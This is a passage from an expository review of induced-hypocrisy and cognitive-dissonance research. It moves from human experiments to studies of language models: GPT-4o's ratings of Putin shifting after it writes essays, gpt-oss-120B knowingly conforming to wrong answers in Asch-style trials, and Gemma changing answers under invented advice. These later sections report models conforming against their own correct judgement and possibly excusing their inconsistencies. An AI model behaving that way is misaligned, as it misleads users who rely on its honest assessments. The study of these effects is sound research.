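As the reminder, some of the women answered a short survey that asked whether they always turned off the water while soaping and always kept their showers as short as possible. Every woman admitted that she did not. Others printed their names on a flyer that called for shorter showers and ended with "If I can do it, so can you!" The student told them that the flyers would go on posters around the campus. Women in the hypocrisy group did both, starting with the survey, while the control group did neither.

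A second researcher was already in the communal shower room with a waterproof stopwatch. She did not know which group each woman was in, and she left her own shower running to avoid setting an example.

| Group (20 women each) | Average shower (seconds) | Turned off the water while soaping |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and flyer (hypocrisy) | 220.5 | 14 of 20 |
| Flyer only | 241.1 | 14 of 20 |
| Survey only | 248.3 | 14 of 20 |
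| Neither (control) | 301.8 | 7 of 20 |

The hypocrisy group took showers 81 seconds shorter than the control group, a statistically significant difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation. The shower room already had a large sign with instructions for everyone to take shorter showers and turn off the water while soaping, so the procedure reduced shower time beyond any effect of those instructions.

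The experiment gives much weaker support to the idea that hypocrisy was responsible. The hypocrisy group did not differ significantly from the women who only signed the flyer or only answered the survey. Signing the flyer shortened showers by 61 seconds among women who had not answered the survey, but by only 28 seconds among women who had. Aronson's account implies that signing should have had a larger effect on the women who had answered the survey. The interaction, calculated from the averages in the table, is (220.5 − 248.3) − (241.1 − 301.8), or about +33 seconds. It was not significant, and shower times varied so much within each group that 80 women were too few to measure it well. All three treated groups had exactly the same result on the other measure, turning off the water.

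Dickerson and colleagues suggest that the flyer and the survey each caused a mild feeling of hypocrisy. The flyer implied that the signer already took short showers, and the survey came just after each woman had said she supported saving water. Mild dissonance might have been enough to make the women turn off the water, since that was an easy and visible first step. This explanation is plausible, but it contradicts the original prediction that only the combination would arouse dissonance.

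The women may also have saved water simply because someone had just made them think about it. Dickerson and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the survey and the sign had already told the hypocrisy group everything in the flyer. Their argument would be stronger if the hypocrisy group had clearly taken shorter showers than the women who only answered the survey.

Dickerson and colleagues also saw their result as evidence against Cooper and Fazio, who held that dissonance requires a bad outcome. A woman who signs a flyer in favor of saving water harms nobody and supports something she believes in. This objection is good only if dissonance, rather than a simple reminder, shortened the showers.

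### The combined evidence

*Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy* (Priolo, Pelt and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 29 published and nine unpublished studies. It found that hypocrisy induction increased both intentions and behavior compared with control groups.

*Consistent or inconsistent?* (Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni, 2022) reports an average effect on intentions of r = 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.46. If the groups are of equal size, this correlation is equivalent to a d of about 0.75, which is large for social psychology. The estimate comes from 19 studies with 1,127 participants in all, or about 59 per study. The 39-laboratory replication of the essay experiment had more than four times as many participants as all 19 studies combined.

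As in research on induced compliance, small samples and selective publication may have inflated the published effects. Priolo and colleagues reduced this risk by searching for unpublished work, but three quarters of the studies they included were published. The size of the estimate is too uncertain to rely on until researchers test it in a study about as large as the essay replication.

People's intentions also tend to change more than their behavior does. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) is a meta-analysis of 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions. On average, a change in intention of d = 0.66 led to a change in behavior of only d = 0.36. At the same ratio, the intentions in the hypocrisy studies would correspond to a change in behavior of about d = 0.4. This estimate is rough, but it is useful because only a minority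 of hypocrisy studies measure behavior, as Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues (2022) note in *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*.

Even when researchers measure behavior, they often measure a different behavior from the one people failed at. In *Being Together in a Situation of Induced Hypocrisy* (Fointiat, 2008), students in France argued for obeying traffic rules and then listed the rules they had broken. Fointiat recorded how many volunteered to hand out flyers for a safety campaign, but not how they drove afterwards. People who feel hypocritical about their driving may find it easier to promote road safety again than to drive more safely.

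Fointiat's results also show how fragile the evidence from a single experiment can be. Four of 25 students volunteered in the control group, six of 24 after writing arguments alone, and eight of 24 after the standard hypocrisy procedure. With groups this small, chance could easily produce the difference between the control group and the standard hypocrisy group. In another hypocrisy group, the students developed their arguments together before listing their own offenses, and 14 of 22 volunteered, clearly more than in the control group. The evidence for a hypocrisy effect in this experiment therefore comes mainly from that group.

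### Whether both steps are necessary

Priolo and colleagues also found that reminding people of their failures, without the advocacy step, can be enough to increase both intention and behavior. *Subjective Norm Rather Than Social Norm in the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm* (Mauduy and Mange, 2023) reports from the same meta-analysis that advocacy alone does not differ significantly from a control condition.

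This finding weakens Aronson's claim that people must preach before their failures trouble them. It fits Festinger's simpler idea better, because people who already support a cause don't need to give a speech to notice that they have failed it. It would also fit an explanation that doesn't involve dissonance, in which people who recall a failure just realize they have something to improve.

A later meta-analysis suggests that the speech can still matter. *Does the First Step of the Induced-Hypocrisy Paradigm Really Matter?* (Mauduy, Priolo and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 studies in which the first step made the standard of behavior very clear with 19 in which it did so only weakly. Hypocrisy induction had a moderate effect when the first step was strong, even compared with a reminder alone, and a weak or non-significant effect when the first step was weak. Other differences between the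 two groups of studies may have contributed to this result.

In an especially mild version of these experiments, Bosone and colleagues recruited 222 people through social media and asked them all to read a text about carbon dioxide emissions, which stressed that everyone was responsible. One group then rated how often they had failed to do six things for the environment in the past month. Their average intention to do better was 5.39 on a seven-point scale, the same as in the control group, which had only read the text. This may be because no one in the experiment had urged anyone else to do anything.

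### Threatened self-image or broken norms

Psychologists disagree about why a clear standard would strengthen the effect. Aronson's explanation is that people who defend a standard publicly have more of their self-image at stake when they break it. Some French researchers, including Mauduy and Priolo, prefer the explanation that people notice their conduct deviates from a social norm and try to reduce the deviation. In their view, the speech helps because it makes people think about the norm, whether or not they feel like hypocrites.

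In their 2022 experiment, Mauduy and colleagues tested whether presenting two norms would have more effect than presenting one. They asked 80 white students in France to consider discrimination against French people of foreign origin. One group read that most students at their university did not discriminate, another read that most students disapproved of discrimination, and a third read both. All three groups then described occasions when they had criticized, avoided or been wary of a foreigner. A control group neither read about the norms nor described such occasions.

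The students then said how many half hours they would spend handing out flyers for an antidiscrimination association. They also played Cyberball, a computer ball-tossing game, with three players they believed were real students but that a program controlled. Photos showed one of these players as black and the others as white, so the researchers could count how often each student threw the ball to the black player. Students who had read about both norms offered more time and threw to the black player more often than those who had read about only one.

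These students told nobody else how to behave, so a feeling of having preached to others can't easily explain the result. But every group that read about a norm also recalled its own failures, so the experiment cannot show whether the students reacted to the conflict between the norm and their failures or only to the information about their classmates.

*Social Norm Deviation as a Process Underlying the Induced-Hypocrisy Effect*, a preprint describing five studies with 774 participants, has since added evidence for this explanation. People with stronger beliefs about the norm showed a larger hypocrisy effect, and their sense of having deviated from the norm statistically accounted for part of it. This kind of analysis is weaker evidence than a direct experiment, because people who feel they have deviated may also differ in other ways.

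Mauduy and Mange tried to strengthen the norm against bullying by tying it to people whose opinion mattered. They worked with 191 pupils aged about 14 at two French middle schools. One group listed reasons why society disapproves of bullying, and another listed reasons why their teachers and other school staff disapprove of it. Both groups then recalled times when they had watched bullying and done nothing, and answered questions about what they would do in future. The control group only answered the questions.

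| Intention to help victims (1–5) | Straight afterwards | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| Society disapproves | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| Teachers and staff disapprove | 3.68 | 3.66 |

The pupils who had thought about their teachers reported the strongest intentions, and most of the difference from the control group remained after a month. This is one of the few hypocrisy studies with a follow-up. However, Mauduy and Mange assigned eight whole classes to the conditions and did not measure intentions beforehand, so some of the difference may have existed before the experiment. They also did not observe whether any pupil later helped a victim. Pupils who had just listed their teachers' reasons for opposing bullying may have known which answers their teachers would want.

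Which of the two explanations is correct affects how far the human findings might apply to language models. A threatened self-image requires a self that the person wants to protect, but a model could compare a record of its conduct with a standard in its context window without having such a self.

### Whether the discomfort causes the change

Priolo and colleagues could not determine whether hypocrisy induction makes people uncomfortable, because too few studies had measured discomfort. The studies that measure feelings mostly find an effect. In Bosone's experiment, people who had rated their own failures reported more negative emotions than the control group (2.66 against 1.93 on a five-point scale) and fewer positive ones. Yousaf and Gobet (2013), in *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, had people advocate religious practices they had recently neglected.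 These people reported more guilt and shame than a control group.

Carrie Fried and Aronson tested whether the discomfort causes the change in 1995, using the method of Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment. They induced hypocrisy about recycling and gave some participants something else to blame for any tension they felt. These participants were less willing to volunteer for recycling than the others. If people had only needed a reminder that recycling was important, having something else to blame should have made no difference. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that discomfort causes the change.

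However, discomfort is not sufficient, because people in Bosone's experiment felt worse about their failures and still did not intend to change. They may have dealt with the discomfort in some other way that few hypocrisy experiments would have detected.

### Changing something other than the behavior

Bosone and colleagues looked for these other responses by asking people what kept them from living in a more environmentally friendly way. Those who had rated their own failures agreed more strongly than the control group that such changes were unnecessary (2.62 versus 1.94 on a seven-point scale). Few of them agreed strongly, but the reminder had made their failures easier to justify and had not made them more willing to change.

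Bosone and colleagues also tested the opposite reminder by having a third group rate how often they had done the same six things, rather than how often they had failed to. This group felt no worse than the control group but agreed more strongly that they had already done enough. Their intentions were somewhat lower (4.91 against 5.39), but the difference was not statistically significant.

How people respond to their own hypocrisy also depends on which option they are given first. *Saying, But Not Doing* describes an experiment that offered people two options, changing their behavior or playing down the importance of what they had done. The researchers varied the order and gave some participants something else to blame for their discomfort. Having something else to blame affected only the response that came first. People seem to have used the first option to relieve their discomfort, whether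 or not it improved their conduct, and then to have had little reason to use the second.

This casts doubt on how well the condom and shower experiments predict behavior elsewhere. The researchers gave people a convenient opportunity to do the right thing and recorded whether they took it. Outside the laboratory, people who have just faced their own hypocrisy may think of an excuse long before they have a chance to act. Similarly, a language model that is shown its inconsistency and immediately asked to explain it may produce an excuse that it would not have produced if asked to repeat the task instead.

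In 1997, Stone, Aronson and others tested whether people reminded of their hypocrisy would change their behavior or, as Steele proposed, protect their self-image by affirming some other value. They made students aware of their hypocrisy about using condoms, then offered some of them a chance to give money to the homeless. When this was the only option, many took it, even though it did nothing about their sexual risks. When they could also buy condoms, most did that instead. People seem to prefer to correct the failure itself if they can do so immediately, but will accept a substitute if they can't.

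Yousaf and Gobet found that affirmation also affects people's feelings. After participants affirmed their religious values, their guilt disappeared, even though they had still neglected the practices they had recommended to others.

People may also give up the attitude. In another recycling experiment, in 1998, Fried publicly identified some participants with their past failures to recycle. Participants whose failures stayed anonymous became more willing to act, as in earlier hypocrisy experiments, but those she identified tended to become less favorable to recycling. Once other people know about a failure, a person may find it easier to claim that they never cared much about the issue. Public exposure of the failure therefore seems to make an attitude easier to abandon, unlike a public speech, which makes it harder.

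The seriousness of the failures may matter too. Fointiat mentions another of her studies, in which hypocrisy induction had no effect on people who recalled many serious offenses. This is hard to reconcile with Festinger's formula, because each added offense should increase the dissonance and the pressure to reduce it. But the formula does not determine how people respond to that pressure. Someone who remembers breaking the speed limit twice can see it as an exception, but if they remember doing it every week, they may decide that they are just a fast driver.

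Allen McConnell and Christina Brown reported in 2010 that how much people change their attitudes after hypocrisy depends on how their self-concept is organized. Some people see themselves in much the same way in every part of life, while others keep roles such as student, daughter and swimmer separate. This may matter because a failure in one role threatens the rest of the self less when the roles are separate.

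Mauduy and Mange say that schools that remind pupils of their own hypocrisy should then guide them towards helping victims, because pupils may otherwise disengage morally from the bullying. A pupil who had felt bad about standing by could then become more comfortable doing so again.

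## Attitude shifts in language models after they write an essay

Researchers can run induced-compliance experiments on a language model with few changes. They ask the model to argue for one side of a question, then ask for its opinion and check whether it has moved towards the essay's position. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, did this with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind ChatGPT at the time. The team included Mahzarin Banaji, a social psychologist at Harvard, and Eddie Harmon-Jones, who has defended the older dissonance experiments against the 39-laboratory replication. Their results started a dispute over whether a model can show anything like dissonance or whether the essay just influences what the model writes next.

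### Essays for and against Vladimir Putin

In the first study, Lehr and colleagues opened 150 chats with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website in October 2024. In 100 of them, the researchers wrote that they needed essays about Vladimir Putin for a future experiment. They told GPT-4o that it could freely choose whether to present him as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had a few essays of one kind and needed more of the other. They asked for favorable essays in half of these chats and critical ones in the other half. In the remaining 50 chats, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution, or bell curve.

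The researchers then announced an unrelated task and asked GPT-4o to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision, each on a seven-point scale. They told it to give its "true perceptions", using its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, and not to base its answers on the previous task. Without this instruction, GPT-4o might have inferred from the request for a favorable essay that the user liked Putin, and rated him highly to agree with them. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the chat so that no answer could influence the others.

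The essay stayed in the context window despite the instruction, so GPT-4o generated every word of its answers from text that included about 600 words of praise or criticism.

Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into a standard score, in which 0 is the average of all the chats and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average was +1.04 after a favorable essay, 0.00 after the control essay on statistics and −1.03 after a critical essay. Compared with the control, favorable essays raised the ratings by d = 2.16 and critical essays lowered them by d = 1.80. In a few answers, GPT-4o described Putin as "slightly to somewhat bad", which corresponds to 2.5 on the scale, but gave him a 3.5. The researchers scored the words and the numbers separately and averaged them.

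They accepted that a context effect could explain this result. A model that predicts text from earlier text may follow praise with more praise, regardless of what it has learned about the subject.

### Offering the model a choice

Lehr and colleagues designed a second, larger study to separate a context effect from something closer to human dissonance. They ran 900 chats, 150 in each of six groups. Three groups received the free-choice wording from the first study. In the other three, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must write a particular essay and that they insisted on it.

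| Essay | Average rating, no choice | d from control | Average rating, choice | d from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.846 | 2.01 | +1.241 | 2.75 |
| Normal distribution (control) | −0.100 | | +0.005 | |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | 1.37 | −1.081 | 1.83 |

Writing an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings in both versions, but the shift was larger when the model nominally had a choice. Relative to the control averages, a favorable essay raised the rating by 0.95 without a choice and by 1.24 with one, while a critical essay lowered it by 0.81 without a choice and by 1.09 with one. Choice therefore added a little under 0.3 in each direction, and the shift without a choice was about three quarters as large as the shift with one.

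Lehr and colleagues argued that a context effect should depend on the essay's content, not on whether the model was free to write it, so if choice makes a difference, something else must be contributing. In the main theories of dissonance and self-perception, choice matters because it connects an act to the person who did it. The researchers concluded that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but stressed that this did not imply consciousness or free will, and called the effect a kind of mimicry.

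Some of the researchers' public descriptions made stronger claims. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Banaji says that the shift was larger when GPT "believed" it had freely chosen the essay. The researchers changed some words in the prompt and recorded the ratings, but they did not measure whether GPT believed this.

The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o had written better essays when it had a choice and then been swayed by the better arguments. To check this, they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin on how clear they were, how favorable they were to Putin, what their author seemed to think of him and how satisfying they would be to a reader who agreed with them. The researchers had planned to ask how persuasive the essays were, but Claude consistently refused to call favorable essays persuasive.

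Claude did find small differences. For example, the favorable essays were more favorable when GPT-4o had a choice (6.41 against 6.28 out of 7). Choice widened the gap between the two kinds of essay by 0.56 standard-score units, and by 0.53 after adjusting for all four ratings. Essay quality, as Claude rated it, therefore explains very little of the effect of choice. The four ratings could still miss differences that affect a language model, such as how often an essay hedges or presents its claims as one side of a debate.

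The two prompts differed in more than whether GPT-4o had a choice. In the choice version, the researchers asked for an essay that could go either way and gave a reason for preferring one side. In the other version, they gave no reason and repeated their demand. GPT-4o may have responded to the insistent tone or to the missing reason. A fairer comparison would keep the reason and tone the same and change only whether the model could refuse.

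### How large the shift was

Lehr and colleagues describe their effect sizes as larger than any found in people. This is true of d, but d is larger when individual answers vary less, and repeated chats with the same model tend to produce more similar answers than different students give about tuition fees. In a small pilot study on the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, every chat in one group rated him 5 and every chat in the matching control group rated him 4. Since the answers within each group did not vary, the researchers could not calculate d.

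Scale points give a better idea of the size of the shift. In the first pilot study on Putin, GPT-4o rated his leadership 3.98 after the control essay and 5.24 after a favorable essay that it had no choice about writing, a difference of 1.26 points, or 21 percent of the scale's six-point range. In the 39-laboratory replication, students who argued for higher fees ended up about half a point above those who wrote the neutral essay, or 6 percent of an eight-point range. GPT-4o's shift was about ten times the students' when measured by d, but only three or four times as a percentage of the range. The comparison is rough because the subjects were different.

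Another problem is that the control rating of 4 on the leadership scale means "neither good nor bad", so neither essay contradicted a clear opinion. In Festinger's theory, someone with no strong view of Putin should feel little dissonance after arguing for either side.

In the third pilot study, some essays took the same side as the model's existing rating. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership style 2.94 in the no-choice control group, which is already on the bad side of the scale. After writing an essay against him, it rated him 2.02. Dissonance theory cannot explain this drop, because the essay did not contradict GPT-4o's existing rating. Bem's self-perception theory or a context effect could explain it.

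### The pilot studies

Before the two main studies, Lehr and colleagues ran 12 smaller ones, in which choice had less consistent effects. They had expected choice to make no difference. In the first pilot, choice made critical essays more effective: the rating of Putin's leadership was 2.10 with choice and 2.88 without. Choice had no effect on favorable essays. The second pilot had a similar result. The third was inconclusive, partly because ChatGPT's memory feature had saved notes in every control chat that offered a choice and in none of the others. In the fourth, about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the effect of choice was small and not statistically significant.

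Lehr and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o between the pilots. They also noticed that its ratings varied between days and between accounts. In the main studies, they ran one chat from each condition on the same day and account so that this variation would affect all conditions equally.

They also tried to strengthen the manipulation by asking GPT-4o, after the essay, to acknowledge in no more than ten words that it had, or had not, chosen freely to write it. The fourth and fifth pilots used the same rating of Xi and 20 chats in each group, but only the fifth included the acknowledgment.

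| Change in the rating of Xi's leadership, compared with control (1–7) | No choice | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable essay, no acknowledgment | +0.33 | +0.30 |
| Favorable essay, acknowledgment | +0.10 | +0.55 |
| Critical essay, no acknowledgment | −1.85 | −2.05 |
| Critical essay, acknowledgment | −0.93 | −1.40 |

When GPT-4o acknowledged whether it had a choice before giving its rating, choice had a significant effect for both favorable and critical essays. Much of this effect came from smaller shifts in the no-choice chats, where a critical essay lowered the rating by only half as much as it had without the acknowledgment. This resembles Bem's account, in which being ordered to write an essay explains why the writer wrote it, so the essay is poor evidence of the writer's opinion. It could also be a context effect, because the acknowledgment added a statement between the essay and the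 rating. The researchers had also slightly changed the wording of the question, and the groups were small.

These pilots come closer than the main studies to showing a model its own conduct. The researchers pointed out what GPT-4o had just done and had it describe the act in a few words, and its later rating changed. They did not point out a contradiction, and they observed no behavior beyond the ratings, so the result concerns only stated values.

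### Whether GPT-4o had to be the author

When Lehr and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, they replaced "cognitive consistency" in the title with "cognitive dissonance". A few months later, the same journal published a short critique by Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*.

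Cummins and colleagues first objected to treating the context window as one hypothesis among several. The words "freely choose" are in that window, so an effect of choice is a context effect too. A sense of self is only one possible explanation for why these particular words have the effect they do. Models also react strongly to other small changes in a prompt, even formatting changes that would mean nothing to a person. Nobody takes those reactions as signs of a self, and Cummins and colleagues saw no evidence that the reaction to choice was any different.

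This is a good objection to the conclusion about selfhood, but it does not explain the direction of the effect. An arbitrary reaction to wording could just as easily have made freely chosen essays less influential. Instead, choice strengthened the effect of both favorable and critical essays. However, Lehr and colleagues revised their prompts during the pilot studies, before running the second study, so that study shows that the effect is real for those prompts, but not that it would occur with different wording.

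The second objection was that if GPT-4o changes its ratings to fit its own conduct, it should matter whether GPT-4o wrote the essay. Cummins and colleagues repeated the first study three times with GPT-4o, first on the ChatGPT website, then through OpenAI's API, and finally with the whole exchange pasted into a single block of text. In some chats the model wrote the essay, and in others the user's message already contained it. In the single-block version, labels attributed the essay to the model or to the user. The ratings moved towards the essay's position in every version, whether the model or the user had supplied it.

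Reading someone else's essay can also persuade people. The reruns show that persuasion by the text is enough to shift GPT-4o's ratings. Lehr and colleagues had largely allowed for this by suggesting that a context effect might explain the shift without choice. The reruns did not vary choice, so they do not test the main result of the second study.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person, pointing out that they had written about mimicry and denied any sign of sentience. They also present new data that, they say, invalidate their critics' evidence. That evidence concerns authorship, so to overturn it, the new data would have to show that an essay shifts GPT-4o's ratings more when the model wrote it than when a user supplied the same text.

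Even a clear effect of authorship would not settle the dispute, because a model can learn to give assistant turns more weight without anything resembling discomfort or a threatened self-image. Chat software marks which turns belong to the user and which to the assistant, and developers train models on text with these marks, so a model can learn this weighting just as it learns to follow a system prompt.

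An experiment that varied both authorship and choice would be more informative. If choice matters because GPT-4o connects the essay to itself, the choice wording should have no effect when the user supplied the essay. If the wording itself makes the model answer more emphatically, it should still have an effect in that case.

### Closer to the textbook than to people

Lehr and colleagues consider GPT-4o's sensitivity to choice humanlike and its large shift without choice unusual, because people who follow an order, they write, usually change their attitudes little, if at all. But the students in the 39-laboratory replication changed their attitudes just as much when they were told to write the essay as when they could refuse. By that evidence, GPT-4o resembles people in changing its attitudes without a choice, but not in changing them more when given one.

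One explanation is that GPT-4o reproduces the textbook account of how people behave in dissonance experiments. Its training text very likely included many descriptions of these experiments, nearly all of which state that free choice strengthens the effect. Lehr and colleagues also took their choice wording from those experiments. If GPT-4o continued the text the way such descriptions usually continue, it would show an effect of choice even if people don't.

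A different experiment shows that a model can behave this way. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment on three models. In the original, several people working for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose had five scripted participants give the wrong answer before the model replied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed in 120 trials when Bose presented the task as a routine group task, but it conformed in 83.3 percent of trials when he said it was a replication of the Asch experiment. In some replies, it gave the correct length and then explained that it was following the group anyway.

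When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols but still named the experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed in 39.2 percent of trials. This suggests that familiar material strengthened the effect. The two Llama models hardly conformed in any of these versions. When Bose also described the model as warm and cooperative, the larger Llama conformed in 46.2 percent of trials with the familiar lines but only 3.8 percent with the invented strings.

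These results give the textbook explanation only partial support. Bose did not test dissonance, and the effects he did test depended on different conditions. Naming the experiment mattered for conformity but not for anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number. He also notes that the word "conformity" in a prompt might work as an instruction to conform. More importantly, Lehr and colleagues never told GPT-4o that it was in a dissonance experiment. Their procedure is closer to the version of Bose's test in which gpt-oss-120B never conformed, even with the textbook materials.

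The effect of choice could also come from ordinary language. Someone who volunteers to write in praise of a politician usually likes that politician more than someone whose boss demands it. A model could learn this pattern from human writing even if its training data included no psychology, and its ratings would follow Bem's logic. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the textbook one, and it also explains why acknowledging that there was no choice weakened the essay's effect.

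The textbook explanation would be less plausible if choice had just as strong an effect in a scenario that looked nothing like a psychology experiment, or in a model whose training text didn't describe dissonance research. It would also be less plausible if human experiments with a stronger manipulation of choice found the classic effect, because GPT-4o would then match both people and textbooks. It would be more plausible if the effect grew when researchers named the theory, or reversed when they told the model that psychologists had found the opposite.

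Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the choice experiment on a newer model. In 2025, *AI Through the Human Lens* tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3, but with contradictory prompts instead of essays. The evidence for an effect of choice therefore comes from a single model in the autumn of 2024. Developers have since changed how they train models, and newer ones often write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could lead a model to set the essay aside, as the researchers had instructed, or give it more text in which to justify agreeing with the essay.

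### Writing the theories as instructions

In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) wrote Festinger's, Aronson's and Bem's theories as sequences of questions for a language model to answer. They then ran classic experiments on simulated people who followed these sequences. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, used Google's Gemma 2 model and a simulation program called Concordia.

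Each simulated person, or actor, has a name, a personality and a set of invented memories. Every two minutes of simulated time, the program gives Gemma 2 a summary of the actor's situation and prompts it for the actor's next action. Another part of the program, the game master, determines what happens as a result and adds it to the actor's memory. The theories differ in the questions that Gemma 2 must answer before the actor does anything.

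| Actor | What Gemma 2 works out before each action |
|---|---|
| Festinger | Three attitudes and three beliefs that bear on the situation, whether any of these or the actor's behavior conflict, and how to resolve a significant conflict |
| Aronson | The same, but only for conflicts that threaten the actor's view of themselves as moral or competent |
| Bem | What kind of person the actor is, what kind of situation this is, and what such a person would do in it |
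| Plain | None of these |

Matyas and colleagues illustrate the Festinger sequence with an actor named Priya, who takes part in a version of the 1959 peg experiment and finds the task tedious. The experimenter, who seems stressed, offers her $5 to tell the next participant, Bob, that the task was enjoyable. Other actors receive $200. The researchers raised both original payments to match modern prices.

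The researchers make Priya's decision for her by adding a memory in which she accepts, along with the thought that 5 dollars is a very small amount. Gemma 2 then lists her attitudes, including that the task was boring and that the payment is too low, and her beliefs, including that she should cooperate with people in authority. When asked to look for conflicts, it finds one between her boredom and her agreement to tell Bob the opposite, which the program records as psychological discomfort.

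Gemma 2 then generates three ways for Priya to resolve the conflict. She could convince herself that 5 dollars is a fair price for a small favor, decide that helping the stressed experimenter matters more than money, or exaggerate how much she enjoyed the task. Its instructions include the claim that people usually rationalize what they have done instead of reversing it. It selects the first option, and the program adds that thought to Priya's memory.

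Priya has found a justification but has not yet changed her opinion of the pegs. By Festinger's formula, a fair payment is a consonant cognition, so it should give her less reason to decide that the task was fun. To reproduce the 1959 result, at least some actors would have to come to like the task more. To check whether any did, Matyas and colleagues asked every actor the original interview questions at each step, then erased the questioning from the actor's memory.

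The researchers report that all three theory-driven actors reproduced the classic pattern in the peg experiment, while the plain actor's attitudes did not change. They found the same in two other experiments. In one, people prepare to eat a dead earthworm and then learn that they can measure it instead. In the other, Brehm's free-choice experiment, actors rated three consumer products on an eight-point scale, chose one of two to keep, and then rated all three again. The researchers ran 50 simulations of Brehm's experiment in each condition.

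| Average rise in the rating of the chosen product | Two similarly rated products | Two differently rated products |
|---|---|---|
| People in Brehm's 1956 study | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Festinger actor | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Aronson actor | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Bem actor | 1.45 | −0.50 |
| Plain actor | 0.20 | 0.02 |

All three theories produced a larger rise after a difficult choice, as in Brehm's study, but none closely matched the human figures. The plain actor's rise was only 0.20, with a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily be due to chance.

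### What the simulations can establish

Matyas and colleagues adjusted the actors and their surroundings by hand until the simulations produced the known results. In early versions, for example, every actor started the day in the same café. This caused unintended conflicts in actors whose personalities did not suit a busy café, so the researchers let each actor start somewhere that suited it better.

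They also had to adjust the test of Steele's idea that affirming an important value reduces dissonance. For the peg experiment, they had the actors affirm respect for authority and helpfulness, which give a reason to do what the experimenter asks. The Festinger and Bem actors responded as expected only when the value gave them such a reason, while the Aronson actor also did so with unrelated values.

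Matyas and colleagues openly acknowledge this tuning and consider it part of the method, because it reveals assumptions that the original theories left unstated. Such gaps may go unnoticed until someone tries to turn a theory into instructions. The simulations show that each theory is enough to produce the classic pattern in Gemma 2 when it is written out in a particular way and given suitable surroundings.

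These results do not show which theory is right about people. The researchers kept adjusting the actors until all three succeeded, so their success is not evidence for one theory over the others. A better test would finalize the actors before running an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, such as Zanna and Cooper's pill study. The human findings used as targets may also be inflated or mistaken, in which case an actor that reproduces them would match the literature but not necessarily how people behave.

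### What the plain actor implies for GPT-4o

The plain actor did not change, which seems to conflict with GPT-4o's large shifts. Lehr and colleagues suggest that language models absorb a general drive for consistency from human writing. If so, one might expect Gemma 2 to show some of it without special instructions. The result counts against the idea that such a drive appears in any model trained on enough text.

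The Gemma 2 experiment is weaker evidence about GPT-4o itself. Gemma 2 is a different model, and it was predicting how a fictional person would behave instead of giving its own rating. Its instructions also emphasized accurate role-play, so if the character remembered a tedious half hour, calling the task dull was accurate role-play regardless of what the character had told Bob.

The amount of persuasive text also differed. GPT-4o had a 600-word argument in its context window when it rated Putin. The plain actor had a brief conversation with Bob, among memories of turning pegs, and Bob replied that a friend had found the same task boring. If GPT-4o's shift is mostly a context effect, it should shrink when there is less one-sided text to continue, which can account for both results. Anyone who attributes the shift to a general drive for consistency would also have to explain why Gemma 2 lacks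 that drive.

Researchers could test this by having the plain actor write a long essay praising peg-turning before rating the task. If its rating rose as GPT-4o's did, the amount of persuasive text would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the difference would more likely come from the model or the role-play. Giving some actors a real chance to refuse would also test the effect of choice. The peg simulation cannot test this because the researchers wrote each actor's agreement into its memory.

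The theory-driven actors show how much instructions can shape a model's response to a contradiction. Gemma 2 found and resolved Priya's contradiction because its instructions were to look for conflicts and propose solutions. It could have changed a belief or an attitude or planned new behavior, but the instructions included the claim that people usually rationalize. Someone who shows a model its own inconsistency may also influence its response through the instructions they give.

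## How language models judge and explain their own past choices

People often judge their own actions more leniently than they would judge the same actions by a stranger. According to dissonance theory, this leniency relieves the discomfort of having acted badly. A language model with a similar bias might defend its own inconsistency instead of correcting it when someone points it out. Researchers test for this bias by showing a model the same answer or action several times and changing who appears to have produced it.

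When a model stands by an earlier choice, it may be defending the choice, reading it from the context window, or agreeing with a user who has just mentioned it. These processes can produce identical replies, but different changes to the prompt should affect each one.

| Process | The model's reply follows | The reply should change when researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | the choice the model made | attribute the same choice to someone else |
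| Retrieval from context | the written record of the choice | alter or remove the record |
| Compliance with the user | what the user seems to think | change the user's apparent opinion |

### Keeping a visible answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked several models which of two latitudes was correct for a particular city. Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which answered 2,000 such questions. The researchers then asked each question again, with the model's first answer either visible in its own turn or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included advice supposedly from another language model, along with that model's accuracy as a percentage. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree with the first answer, disagree or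 say nothing.

| How often Gemma changed its first answer | Answer visible | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| All kinds of advice, with the answer attributed to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

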